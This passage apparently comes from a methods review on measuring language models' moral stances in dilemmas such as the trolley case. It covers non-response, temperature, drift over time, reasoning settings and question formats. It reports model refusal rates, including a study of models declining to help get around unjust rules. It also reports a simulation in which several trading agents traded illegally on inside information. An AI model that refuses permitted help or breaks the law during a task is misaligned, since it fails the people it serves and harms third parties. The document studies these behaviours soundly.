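Researchers can bound the effect of non-response without guessing how the model would have answered. Let U be the share of utilitarian answers, N the share of non-responses, and q the unknown fraction of non-responses that would have been utilitarian. If forcing an answer would not have changed the model's definite answers, the utilitarian rate would have been U + qN, which lies between U and U + N because q is between 0 and 1. For GPT-4o on the trolley question, the range is 30.3% to 79.3%.

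GPT-4o gave fewer Yes answers in the replication than in the original study by Pfeffer and colleagues (30.3%, down from 41.5%), mostly because it answered less often rather than because it moved away from the utilitarian option. No answers fell by almost as much, from 30.7% to 20.7%, and non-responses rose from 27.8% to 49.0%. Among committed answers, the utilitarian share was 57.5% in the original study and 59.4% in the replication, a difference well within sampling error.

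Non-response can't fully explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, however. In the replication, o3-mini answered Yes every time, while GPT-4o would have reached only 79.3% even if every missing answer had been a Yes. Non-response also can't explain the whole effect of describing the case in full. In the smaller run nine days later, GPT-4o's Yes rate on the original prompt would have been at most 83% if it had been forced to answer every time, compared with 100% on the full description.

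The footbridge results are less certain, because the reasoning models refused so often. The table gives the same calculation for 1,000 replies per model.

| Footbridge, original prompt | Yes | No | Neither | Yes among committed | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Pfeffer and colleagues | 0.0% | 89.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0–11.0% |
| o1-mini, Pfeffer and colleagues | 40.1% | 19.4% | 40.5% | 67.4% | 40.1–80.6% |
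| GPT-4o, Himmelreich | 0.1% | 96.1% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.1–3.9% |
| o3-mini, Himmelreich | 3.4% | 8.1% | 88.5% | 29.6% | 3.4–91.9% |
| o3, Himmelreich | 10.2% | 37.1% | 52.7% | 21.6% | 10.2–62.9% |

The ranges for GPT-4o and o1-mini in the original study do not overlap, so o1-mini was more likely than GPT-4o to endorse the push on that prompt, however one treats the missing answers. The data cannot show whether o1-mini or its successor, o3-mini, was more utilitarian. The utilitarian share of committed answers fell from 67.4% for o1-mini to 29.6% for o3-mini, but o3-mini committed in only 115 of 1,000 replies, and its possible range contains the whole of o1-mini's.

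Himmelreich's other prompts give conflicting evidence about which answer o3-mini's refusals replaced. When he changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", refusals fell from 86 to 52 in 100 and Noes rose from 12 to 46, while Yeses stayed at 2. This suggests that o3-mini would otherwise have answered No in the cases it refused, unless it just favored the word that now came first. But when he described the case in full, the refusals disappeared and o3-mini endorsed the push 71 times. So neither dropping the refusals nor counting them as Noes gives a trustworthy score for the original prompt.

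### Counting a refusal as a decision to do nothing

Some researchers count non-responses as the deontological option. In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini and told them to choose between intervening and doing nothing. GPT-3.5 often declined to choose. In their main analysis, they treated intervening as the utilitarian choice and counted every abstention as a choice to do nothing. They concluded that the newer models had a stronger utilitarian bias.

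Their published counts make it possible to separate the abstentions.

| No moral instruction | Intervene | Do nothing | Abstain | Intervene among committed | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.6% | 22.4% | 24.0% | 70.5% | 53.6–77.6% |
| GPT-4 | 79.1% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 81.8% | 79.1–82.4% |
| o3-mini | 75.8% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

Much of the reported utilitarian shift came from later models abstaining less often. GPT-4 intervenes 25.5 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5 when abstentions are counted as inaction, but 11.3 points more often when only committed answers are counted. The gap between o3-mini and GPT-3.5 shrinks from 22.2 points to 5.3, and o3-mini's score falls within the range of possible scores for GPT-3.5.

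The same coding affects Engel and colleagues' test of moral instructions. In one version, they told the models that human dignity forbids weighing lives against each other. They also ran a second analysis that kept abstention as its own category. After adjusting for differences between the models, this instruction reduced interventions by about 27 points, while abstentions rose by 24 points and decisions to do nothing rose by less than 3. On average, models mostly responded to the instruction by abstaining, although o3-mini, which never abstained without an instruction, responded by choosing to do nothing.

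### Whether refusing is a deontological act

There is a serious argument for treating refusal as deontological. Engel and colleagues describe a strict view that human lives cannot be traded against each other, and a person who holds this view might well decline to compare one life with five. If the person at the lever declines and does nothing else, the trolley continues towards the five, just as it does under the deontological option. GPT-3.5's refusal rate also varied with the moral principle it was given. It abstained in 5.4% of cases when told to save as many lives as possible and in 69.1% when told that dignity forbids weighing lives.

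GPT-3.5's response to another of their instructions weakens this evidence. When they told it that dignity *does* allow some weighing of lives, it abstained even more often, in 80.2% of cases. If an objection to weighing lives had caused the refusals, this permission should have reduced them. The results fit better with the model abstaining when the instructions made the choice seem harder.

The argument from outcomes also does not hold when the model is only giving advice. If a user asks "Should I pull the lever?" and the model declines to answer, the user can still pull it. Even when the model is supposed to make the decision, a refusal can be counted as the deontological option only if that option is to do nothing. For the official who had promised to publish a harmful report, the deontological option was to publish it.

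Deontologists, like utilitarians, usually have a verdict on the trolley cases, so a response that gives neither answer does not match the deontological view of either case.

Himmelreich argues that non-response is not evidence of a moral stance. To the objection that refusing may reflect moral training, or even sophistication, he replies that GPT-4o often discussed the dilemma at length after saying it could not answer. Its refusal rate also changed between dates on an identical prompt. His results for o3-mini support his argument more strongly, because the model usually endorsed the push in the footbridge question once it had the details. That would be unexpected if it had refused earlier because it objected to using a person as a means.

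Evidence from other tasks also suggests that a refusal may not follow from a model's moral reasoning. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed without legitimate authority or open to justified exceptions. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reasons against following the rule but declined to help. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 70% of the rationales in models' refusals of harmful requests were ethical. Such moral language is weak evidence of a model's position on a dilemma, because a model can give an ethical reason for not answering without favoring either side.

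A refusal can express a different moral position, about who should decide. Engel and colleagues compare GPT-3.5's refusals to what the legal scholar Alexander Bickel called the passive virtues, the ways a court avoids ruling on a controversial case. Some refusals included the normative claim that a language model should not decide moral dilemmas, which a utilitarian could accept as readily as a deontologist. This claim appeared in a minority of the abstentions that Engel and colleagues sorted by the reasons given. In the largest group, with 8,360 replies, the model mostly apologized and declined. Another 3,729 replies referred to being an AI or a language model, and 1,940 mentioned harm or ethical complexity.

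Counting refusals as deontological probably gets a model's lean right in some cases. Without a moral instruction, GPT-3.5 abstained on the footbridge case 75% of the time and chose to do nothing in 24% of replies, so almost every answer that made a choice was against pushing the man. When told to save as many lives as possible, it still never chose to push him. These choices are good evidence that GPT-3.5 leaned against pushing, whether or not its refusals had any moral meaning.

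## Temperature, repeated runs and changes over time

Two researchers can give a model the same dilemma in the same words, treat its refusals the same way and still report different scores, because the score also depends on how the software samples answers, how much reasoning they request and when they run the test.

### What temperature does to a weak lean

A model's probabilities for the next token come from raw scores. Temperature, T, is the number the software divides these scores by before converting them into probabilities. With only two possible answers, the probability of the utilitarian one is:

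- p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

Here d, the model's lean, is the raw score of the utilitarian answer minus that of the deontological one. The table shows the formula's results for a weak lean of d = 0.4.

| Temperature | Probability of the utilitarian answer | Expected utilitarian answers in 20 such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 20 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 20 |

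At temperature 0, the software always picks the more probable answer. On a test of twenty dilemmas, a model that slightly favors the utilitarian answer every time therefore gets the same perfect utilitarian score as a model that strongly favors it every time. Researchers often choose temperature 0 to make their results reproducible, but they then can't tell from the answers how strongly a model favors one option.

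In this formula, temperature can move p toward or away from 50%, but never across it. Order and wording can change d, so they can reverse the majority answer. Suppose that listing the utilitarian answer first adds 0.6 to the lean of 0.4, and listing it second subtracts 0.6. At temperature 1, the model picks the utilitarian answer 73% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, for an average of 59%. At temperature 0, these rates become 100% and 0%. The choice now appears to depend entirely on order, and the counterbalanced average of 50% no longer shows the lean.

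The formula applies to a one-token answer. When a model writes its reasoning first, temperature affects every word of that reasoning, and its effect on the verdict is harder to predict.

### Temperature beside wording and order

Most studies that vary the temperature on moral questions find small effects. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.5 and found no relevant differences at 0. An EMNLP paper (2025) that put 14 models in the role of a teacher found that temperature mattered much less than the language of the test or whether the model reasoned first. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) scored models' verdicts on moral dilemmas at temperatures 0 and 1. The scores of all ten individual models shifted in the same direction, by 0.03 to 0.12.

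Rankings seem to be steadier still. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that when Llama 3.3 70B chose between countries, its rankings at five lower temperatures all correlated at 0.976 or more with its ranking at temperature 1. These choices were not moral dilemmas, but the formula predicts the same stability for moral dilemmas because temperature changes the size of a lean's effect, not its direction. Temperature also has little effect when a lean is strong. With d = 5, the model already gives the favored answer 99% of the time at temperature 1.

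Scores for consistency between runs are the exception, because they depend directly on temperature. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a robustness score that rises without limit as temperature approaches 0, because the answers stop varying. The five OpenAI models kept the same robustness ranking at every temperature tested, but a robustness score means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature.

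The largest effect comes from an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. Libert and colleagues used a simulation in which a trading agent can break the law by acting on inside information. They ran it 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Separately, at temperature 0.7, they changed details such as the wording, tool names and the company name while keeping the decision the same.

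| Model | Rate of illegal trading across temperatures | Spread across temperatures | Spread across versions of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% to 53% | 48 points | 71 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% to about 30% | about 28 points | 49 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 59% to 76% | 17 points | 71 points |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |

For every model that ever traded illegally, changing the text affected the rate of illegal trading more than changing the temperature did. Llama 3.3 70B's rate ranged from 0% to 88.7% depending on the company's name. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the text, because the researchers tried many versions and measured the spread between the two most extreme. The closest figures for the effect of order come from Oh and Demberg, who swapped the contents of the two cases and found that, in four models, between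 19% and 78% of choices flipped. A flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it can't be compared directly with a change in an overall rate.

DeepSeek's 5% trade rate at temperature 0 is odd, since a model that always takes its top-scoring token should trade either every time or never. Repeated runs of 300 differed by 3 to 10 points, and lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. Madur set the temperature to 0 for three of five models, and some verdicts still changed between identical requests, though on at most 7 of 100 scenarios. Small rounding differences on the provider's servers are a likely cause, because they can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied. Setting the temperature to 0 therefore hides how strongly a model leans toward an answer and doesn't guarantee that the answer is reproducible. Providers fix the temperature for many reasoning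 models, so researchers can't change it.

### Many answers, few dilemmas

Repeating a prompt reduces the random error from sampling. In Himmelreich's test, GPT-4o answered Yes to the original trolley prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 replies, with a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 33%. But it answered Yes every time when the prompt described the case in full. The interval is a fair estimate for one prompt on one day, and more repeats of that prompt would not have accounted for the effect of changing the wording.

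The same problem arises with dilemmas. Suppose a researcher poses k dilemmas n times each and averages the answers:

- variance of the average = B/k + W/(kn)

B is the variance of the true utilitarian rate across dilemmas, and W is the average variance of single answers to the same dilemma. Repeating each dilemma more times reduces only the error that comes from W. If the rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, B is 0.09 and W is 0.16.

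| Dilemmas | Answers to each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 6.7 points |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 3.6 points |

A researcher who treated the 20,000 answers as independent would report a standard error of 0.35 points, about 19 times too small. The unit of inference is therefore the dilemma, not the call to the model. The exception is a claim about only those 20 dilemmas, for which B drops out. Few studies make such a narrow claim, since "more utilitarian" is meant to describe a model's answers to dilemmas in general.

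Huang follows this rule by resampling whole dilemmas. On the study's rating questions, repeated runs added little information. In the typical configuration, variation between responses to identical requests accounted for 9.8% of the variance across equivalent forms of a question, and differences between the forms accounted for the rest. The choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" made the most difference. In 40% of the cases where Huang repeated a rating question, the model gave the same rating every time, even at temperature 1. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore usually learn more from new wordings and dilemmas than from further runs.

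### Temperature and decisiveness

A model may give the same answer on almost every run because the temperature is low or because the model is decisive, which in Huang's fit means a small s. If the form of the question has no effect, the lean is the rated stance divided by s. At temperature 1, a stance of +0.2 with s = 0.5 gives the lean of 0.4 used above and 60% utilitarian answers. With s = 0.05, the same stance gives a lean of 4 and 98% utilitarian answers.

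Researchers cannot separate T from s using the answers alone, because halving either one changes the answers in exactly the same way. Huang therefore used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, whose raw scores are accessible. Comparing those scores with how often each answer came up gave an effective temperature of 0.90 for Qwen and 1.00 for Nemotron, close to the actual setting of 1. The value of s was 0.27 for Qwen and 0.30 for Nemotron. When the models reasoned before answering, s fell by about half, although the temperature setting stayed the same.

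Two models are a small sample, but the result suggests that studies of reasoning could mistake a drop in s for a change in stance. If reasoning halves s, a model with the stance in the example goes from 60% to 69% utilitarian answers without favoring the utilitarian option any more strongly.

### The same model name on a different day

On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o answered Yes to Himmelreich's original trolley prompt 30.3% of the time. On 14 March, the same dated version answered Yes to the same prompt in 14 of 100 requests. Chance would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand tries. Nothing suggests a gradual slide during the first session either, since each quarter of it gave between 30.0% and 30.4%. (That is surprisingly even, as four independent batches of 250 would usually differ by several points.)

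The main change was in how often GPT-4o answered, with non-responses rising from 49% to 69%. Among the replies that gave an answer, the share of Yes fell from 59% to 45%, but the 45% comes from only 31 replies, so the true share may not have changed. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI altered its safety filters or some other part of the system around the model. The cause remains unknown because Himmelreich did not record the code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify the server configuration.

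In a second case, Huang compared 768 matched trials of "claude-sonnet-4-6" from June and August 2026, seven weeks apart. Anthropic documents that name as a fixed version whose weights do not change, though the software that serves it may.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text at the low setting | 279 characters | 0 characters |
| Order effect, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
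| Yes/no bias, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |

The order effect roughly halved, while the yes/no bias stayed the same to three decimal places, so tracking only the yes/no bias would have missed the change. Over the same period, the model began refusing the two dilemmas about a vet. The halving was measured on only 11 matched groups, but two larger comparisons found similar drops. The prompts were also not identical between rounds, because both rounds went through a program that adds the current date to each request.

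Some changed answers reflect noise rather than drift in the model's stance. When Huang sent identical prompts to GPT-5.6-Luna 3 to 14 days apart, only 85.6% of the answers matched, but the average stance moved by just 0.001. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 98.8% of answers matched after two weeks.

How a model is accessed can also affect the stances it expresses. Google's command-line program for developers adds a general instruction, descriptions of 15 tools and details of the session to each question. Gemini 3 Flash's stances through this kind of program correlated at only 0.70 with its stances through direct access, and differed by an average of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to +1. Some of that difference may be due to changes over time, because the two rounds took place on different dates.

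### Reasoning effort as a setting

The label "with reasoning" covers very different treatments, because researchers can request more or less reasoning but a request does not guarantee that any takes place. At the low setting, Huang found no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6, 99.1% of calls to Claude Sonnet 5 and 60.5% of calls to Luna. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. Madur chose a light reasoning setting for each of five models, and average use ranged from 33 tokens for Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

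Turning on the reasoning setting can change a model's behavior even when it hardly reasons. Sonnet 4.6 refused at least 471 of 480 requests to rate the vet dilemmas with reasoning off or low, but none with the 8,000-token budget in the same few days. Huang notes that setting a budget adds a constant 29 tokens to the recorded input, which suggests that Anthropic's servers insert some text.

The table shows how the response biases changed with the requested effort. Negative values mean a bias towards "no", the last answer or the negative verdict.

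| Model and setting | Yes/no bias | Word term | Position term | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8,000 tokens | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, none | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
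| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high | −0.09 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.22 |

Reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's large bias. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the position bias but left the bias towards the word "no" unchanged. GPT-5.4 mini developed a bias towards "yes" at low effort, and high effort removed only part of it. Luna's yes/no bias hardly changed, but its verdict attachment fell by almost half. That fall may apply only to questions about approving and opposing, since Huang tested the fully rewritten questions on Luna only with reasoning off.

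Huang points out that the Sonnet 4.6 trials at maximum effort took place about two weeks after the others, so the drop of 0.11 in the position term combines the effect of reasoning with any drift. The order effect had moved by 0.085 between June and August without reasoning. If much of that shift happened during those two weeks, reasoning had a smaller effect than the table suggests.

Effects on the verdicts themselves were smaller in Madur's study. Enabling reasoning changed the majority verdict of three runs in 1% of scenarios each for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of those changes would probably have appeared even between two sets of runs at the same setting.

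## Forced choices, rating scales and stated reasons

A researcher can have a model choose between two options, rate its agreement with a statement, explain a decision, or answer in its own words. The same model can get opposite labels from these tests. On an agreement scale, a June 2023 version of GPT-4 rejected harming some people to help others more firmly than members of the public do. But GPT-4 usually chose the utilitarian option in Engel and colleagues' forced choices. The two tests differ in content as well as format, so this contrast alone can't show how much the format matters.

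### Agreement scales

The GPT-4 ratings come from the Greatest Good Benchmark, which Marraffini and colleagues built from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a psychological questionnaire with nine statements. Five concern impartial beneficence, the idea that people should help everyone equally, even at great personal cost. One of the statements is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone with kidney failure. The other four concern instrumental harm, which means hurting some people to help a larger number. One of these is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds.

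People answer on a scale from 1 to 7 with labels only at 1, 4 and 7. For the models, Marraffini and colleagues wrote six versions of the instructions that list all seven answers. Two versions use words alone, one starting with "strongly disagree" and the other with "strongly agree". The other four add numbers, with 7 meaning strong agreement in two versions and strong disagreement in two, and each pair lists the answers once from 1 to 7 and once from 7 to 1. Fifteen models from 2023 and 2024 rated every statement ten times in each version, for a total of 540 calls per model. The models reasoned before they answered, and GPT-3.5 then turned each reply into a number.

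The table shows a few of the averages, after conversion to a scale on which 7 always means strong agreement.

| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Yi 6B | 5.37 | 3.72 |
| 282 members of the public | 3.65 | 3.31 |

Gemini Pro 1.0 was more utilitarian than the public about helping and less utilitarian about harming. Most of the models showed the same pattern. Ten of the 14 models with a usable score for impartial beneficence scored significantly above the public, and nine of the 11 with a usable score for instrumental harm scored significantly below it. Labeling these models simply "utilitarian" or "deontological" would misdescribe their answers to one half of the questionnaire.

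Reversing the scale cancels a bias toward particular numbers or list positions, but not a tendency to agree. Agreement counts as utilitarian on all nine statements, so a model that strongly agreed with everything would score 7 in every version. This tendency can't explain why most models scored high on the beneficence statements and low on the harm statements, but it could still raise their beneficence scores and hide part of their opposition to harm. Researchers could cancel it only by adding statements that a utilitarian would reject, such as "It is wrong to torture an innocent person even to stop a bomb."

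### What an average of 4 can mean

Averaging over reversed scales also creates a problem, because several very different models end up with a score of 4, the neutral point. The table gives the results for five hypothetical models on the four numbered versions.

| Hypothetical model | Scores when 7 means "agree" | Scores when 7 means "disagree" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
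| Always answers "7" | 7 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Always answers "5" | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 1 to 7 | 1 to 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Always answers "neither agree nor disagree" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Strongly agrees with half the statements and strongly disagrees with the rest | 7 or 1 | 7 or 1 | 4 | 3 |

A model that always answers "7" looks neutral on average, and only the spread shows that it ignored the statements. Marraffini and colleagues therefore discarded measurements with high variance. They took two measurements for each model and judged 25 of the 30 consistent. The discarded ones were both scores for Falcon 40B and the instrumental harm scores for Falcon 7B, Llama 3 8B and Yi 34B.

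They acknowledge that they set the cut-off by looking at a histogram. The largest standard deviation they kept was 1.85 and the smallest they dropped was 2.28. Random guessing has a standard deviation of 2, which falls between these values, so a model that guessed might have passed or failed depending on where they set the cut-off.

A more precise cut-off would not fix everything. The model that always answers "5" ignores the statements just as completely as the one that always answers "7", but its standard deviation is lower than those of 24 of the 25 models that Marraffini and colleagues kept. The model with firm but divided views answers every statement consistently and would still fail, because the benchmark calculates the spread across different statements as well as across different versions of the same one. A better check would compare a statement's average when 7 means agreement with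 its average when 7 means disagreement. The two averages would be identical for the model with firm views.

Refusals may also have skewed the averages. GPT-3.5 recorded a 0 when a model would not answer, and the paper doesn't explain whether the averages excluded these zeros. The scale starts at 1, so if the averages included them, each refusal counted as a stronger rejection of utilitarianism than the strongest possible disagreement.

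Marraffini and colleagues also tried 90 new statements, written by GPT-4 in the style of the original nine and reviewed by three experts in utilitarianism. Nine models gave similar averages on the old and new sets. This makes it less likely that the results depend on quirks of the original nine sentences, but the statistical test was lenient. It required only that the averages differ by less than one point, and Falcon 7B did not clearly meet that standard on instrumental harm. That margin is too wide to confirm differences as small as the 0.4 points between Yi 6B's score for instrumental harm and the public's.

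### Scoring the reasons

Some researchers hope to learn more from a model's reasons than from its verdict. Samway and colleagues wrote 640 versions of the self-driving-car dilemma, varying the size of each group and the age, gender, social status and fitness of the people in danger. They prompted the model either to reason before deciding or to decide before explaining. They then used a second model to sort the reasons into their sixteen types of consequentialist and deontological reasoning.

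| Average across models | Decision first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Choices (1 = always saves the larger group) | 0.641 | 0.792 |
| Reasons (+1 = all consequentialist, −1 = all deontological) | 0.230 | 0.052 |

Asking for the reasoning first therefore made the models' choices more utilitarian and their reasons more deontological. Preference training had the same effect on OLMo 2 13B. Samway and colleagues also found no strong correlation across models between the scores for choices and for reasons, so ranking models by one score would give a different order from ranking them by the other.

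The models' choices and stated reasons may still be consistent. The score for choices uses only scenarios with unequal groups, while the score for reasons also includes scenarios with equal groups, where counting lives doesn't favor either group. Every model gave more deontological reasons in those scenarios. A deontologist could also choose to save the larger group, as with the lever.

The rise in the score for choices may itself be partly an artifact. When the order of the options is balanced, a model that always picks option A scores 0.5. Suppose that a model picks by position in some cases and saves the larger group in all the others. If *f* is the fraction of cases in which it responds to the content, its score is 0.5 + 0.5*f*. The rise from 0.641 to 0.792 would then mean that *f* rose from 28% to 58%. On this account, reasoning first would make the model respond to the content more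 often without strengthening its preference for saving the larger group. The true explanation is probably less extreme, but Samway and colleagues did find that models with higher scores for saving the larger group also changed their choices less when the order of the options changed.

People state their reasons differently when working out a decision than when defending one, and the same may be true of models. A model that reasons first might write that all lives have equal value, and then that saving five is better than saving one. If it decides first, it might mention only the five lives. The first reply would get a more deontological score even though both defend the same choice on the same grounds. Samway and colleagues suggest instead that models that decide first rely on associations from training and then construct consequentialist justifications.

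The prompts also differed in one word, the heading for the reasoning. It was "Scratchpad" when the reasoning came first and "Reasoning" when it came second, because models that saw "Scratchpad" tended to reason first whatever the instructions said. Changing the heading was a sensible way to make the models follow the order, but as a result the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of order.

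### Which theory a reason belongs to

The scores also depend on which theory each kind of reason is taken to support. "Save the vulnerable" counts as deontological, although a consequentialist could think harm to vulnerable people is worse. A similar reason, saving the weaker person so that everyone has a better chance of surviving, counts as consequentialist. If a model writes only that it would save the elderly man because he is frail, either category could fit.

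Rewarding someone for past contributions to society counts as consequentialist, but it looks more like a judgment about what people deserve, since saving a retired surgeon cannot change what the surgeon has already done. Concern for animals' well-being counts as deontological, although a utilitarian who weighs pleasure and pain has an obvious reason to include animals.

Equality is the most consequential case. Samway and colleagues classify appeals to the moral equality of all individuals as deontological, while the Oxford scale scores agreement that people should care equally about everyone's well-being as utilitarian. A model that stressed equal concern for everyone could therefore get opposite labels from the two instruments. In the car dilemmas, the models that appealed to equality most often also tended to save the larger group most often, which makes sense if five equal lives count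 for more than one.

The second model lists the reasons in order of relevance. The first reason gets a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. If a reply cites the number of lives first and equality second, and equality counts as deontological, its score is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about +0.33. If equality counted as consequentialist, the same reply would score +1.

Samway and colleagues concede that some reasons could fit either theory. Their accuracy check tested only whether Gemini 2.5 Flash put reasons into the same sixteen categories as human coders did, so it can't show whether each category belonged to the right theory. The agreement was good, with an F1 score of 0.82 (a measure that combines missed and false labels, with a maximum of 1). But the check covered only 64 replies, all from prompts that asked for reasoning before the decision, so it would have missed errors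 that were more common in explanations written afterward.

Stated reasons can still reveal differences that choices don't. When the models reasoned before choosing, they saved the larger group at similar rates in dilemmas about age (0.783) and gender (0.820), but their reasons scored +0.364 for age and −0.143 for gender. Samway and colleagues suggest that people often discuss age in terms of years of life left and gender in terms of fairness. The scores reflect a real difference in how the models discuss the two subjects, even if one rejects the labels.

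### Answers in the model's own words

Asking for a free answer avoids both the numbers on a scale and the need to classify reasons. Huang gave models the dilemma and its two courses of action, then asked for a decision in the model's own words, using one of twelve prompts. One prompt told the model to state the single course it would take and not to answer with yes, no or a letter. A second model then recorded whether the reply chose the utilitarian option, chose the deontological option or made no clear commitment, with refusals recorded separately.

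The responses were easy to code as choices. Judges from two model families found that 97.5% of 23,035 responses, drawn from 21 of the 23 configurations, committed to a course of action. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the response had committed to anything. Reversing the order of the judge's options or replacing its labels with neutral ones never changed a judgment from one choice to the other.

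Huang also read 120 of the hardest cases without seeing the judges' answers. He almost always agreed with them about which course a reply favored, but he agreed with one judge only 88% of the time, and with the other only 78%, about whether it committed to a course at all. These cases were chosen for their difficulty, so agreement would be higher on ordinary replies. The results suggest that this method counts undecided answers less reliably than utilitarian and deontological ones.

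Huang used the same dilemmas in every format, so his results test the effect of format better than the contrast between GPT-4's ratings and its choices does. For each configuration, he correlated the free answers across dilemmas with the graded ratings and with the stance from paired yes/no questions. The median correlation was 0.87 in both cases. A forced choice can therefore produce much the same results as free text if the researcher balances the form of the question.

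Two formats can correlate at 0.87 and still give a model different overall labels. Suppose a model's ratings on three dilemmas are −0.4, 0 and +0.4, and its free answers score 0, +0.4 and +0.8. The two sets correlate perfectly, yet the ratings average out as neutral and the free answers as utilitarian. The correlation is therefore good evidence that both formats show the same pattern in which dilemmas elicit more utilitarian responses, but weaker evidence that they give similar measures of how utilitarian the model is.

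*D2VBench* (2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark for sorting open replies into two opposing positions, which it considers effectively multiple choice. This criticism partly applies to Huang's method. The models were given two courses of action and told to pick one, so the 97.5% shows that they can commit when told to, but not that they would if a user simply described the problem. Unlike a true forced choice, though, the method allows for replies that don't commit.

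Free text also doesn't ensure that a model's answers are consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translated models' replies to related questions into formal logic and checked them for contradictions. One contradiction was apparent only when two replies were compared. One reply treated following company policy without exception as the only right course, while the other treated looking for alternatives as an obligation.

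### The dispute over forced choice

The best-known case against forced choice comes from research on politics. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied a questionnaire of 62 political propositions, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave it to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an answer. Röttger and colleagues argued that a side the model takes only under pressure is poor evidence of its values.

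Without pressure to choose, the models of January 2024 often took no side. Three of the four GPT models tested gave no valid answers, and the fourth gave one. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only 75.8% of the propositions. Compliance also depended on the kind of pressure. The Llama 2 models complied when told to pick an option but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job.

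Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to express a clear opinion in a more realistic setting, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice format to mostly disagreeing in free writing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any proposition. Because the changes all went in one direction, they look more like a general tendency to agree in one format, or to disagree in the other, than like separate changes of opinion on each issue.

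The free answers were also unstable. Across ten writing prompts, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 13 propositions, and Mistral did so with ten. With multiple choice, the numbers were 23 and 14. Free answers were therefore somewhat more stable, but a researcher who used only one writing prompt could still have reported the wrong view. Röttger and colleagues recommended testing models in the settings where people use them and limiting claims to those settings.

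These models are long out of date, and later ones seem to choose a side more readily. Sauter and Schirmer found that Llama 2 7B often had a middling probability of breaking the rule, while GPT-5.1 and other recent models usually had a strong preference in each scenario, most often for keeping the rule. But their questions forced a choice, so the result doesn't show how often recent models would decline to choose if they could.

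Later studies also disagree about how forcing a choice affects answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews some research in which removing the fixed options strengthened the effects under study, and other research in which models answered fairly consistently with or without them. No general correction converts forced answers into free-form ones.

The main argument for forcing a choice is that it produces comparable data. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could put themselves first, put others first or take a balanced course. Every model chose the balanced course every time, so the researchers could not distinguish between the models. They then removed the balanced option and asked, for example, whether to keep all of $100 or donate all of it. They could now measure which extreme each model preferred, but the pilot had already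 shown that the models preferred the balanced option to either extreme.

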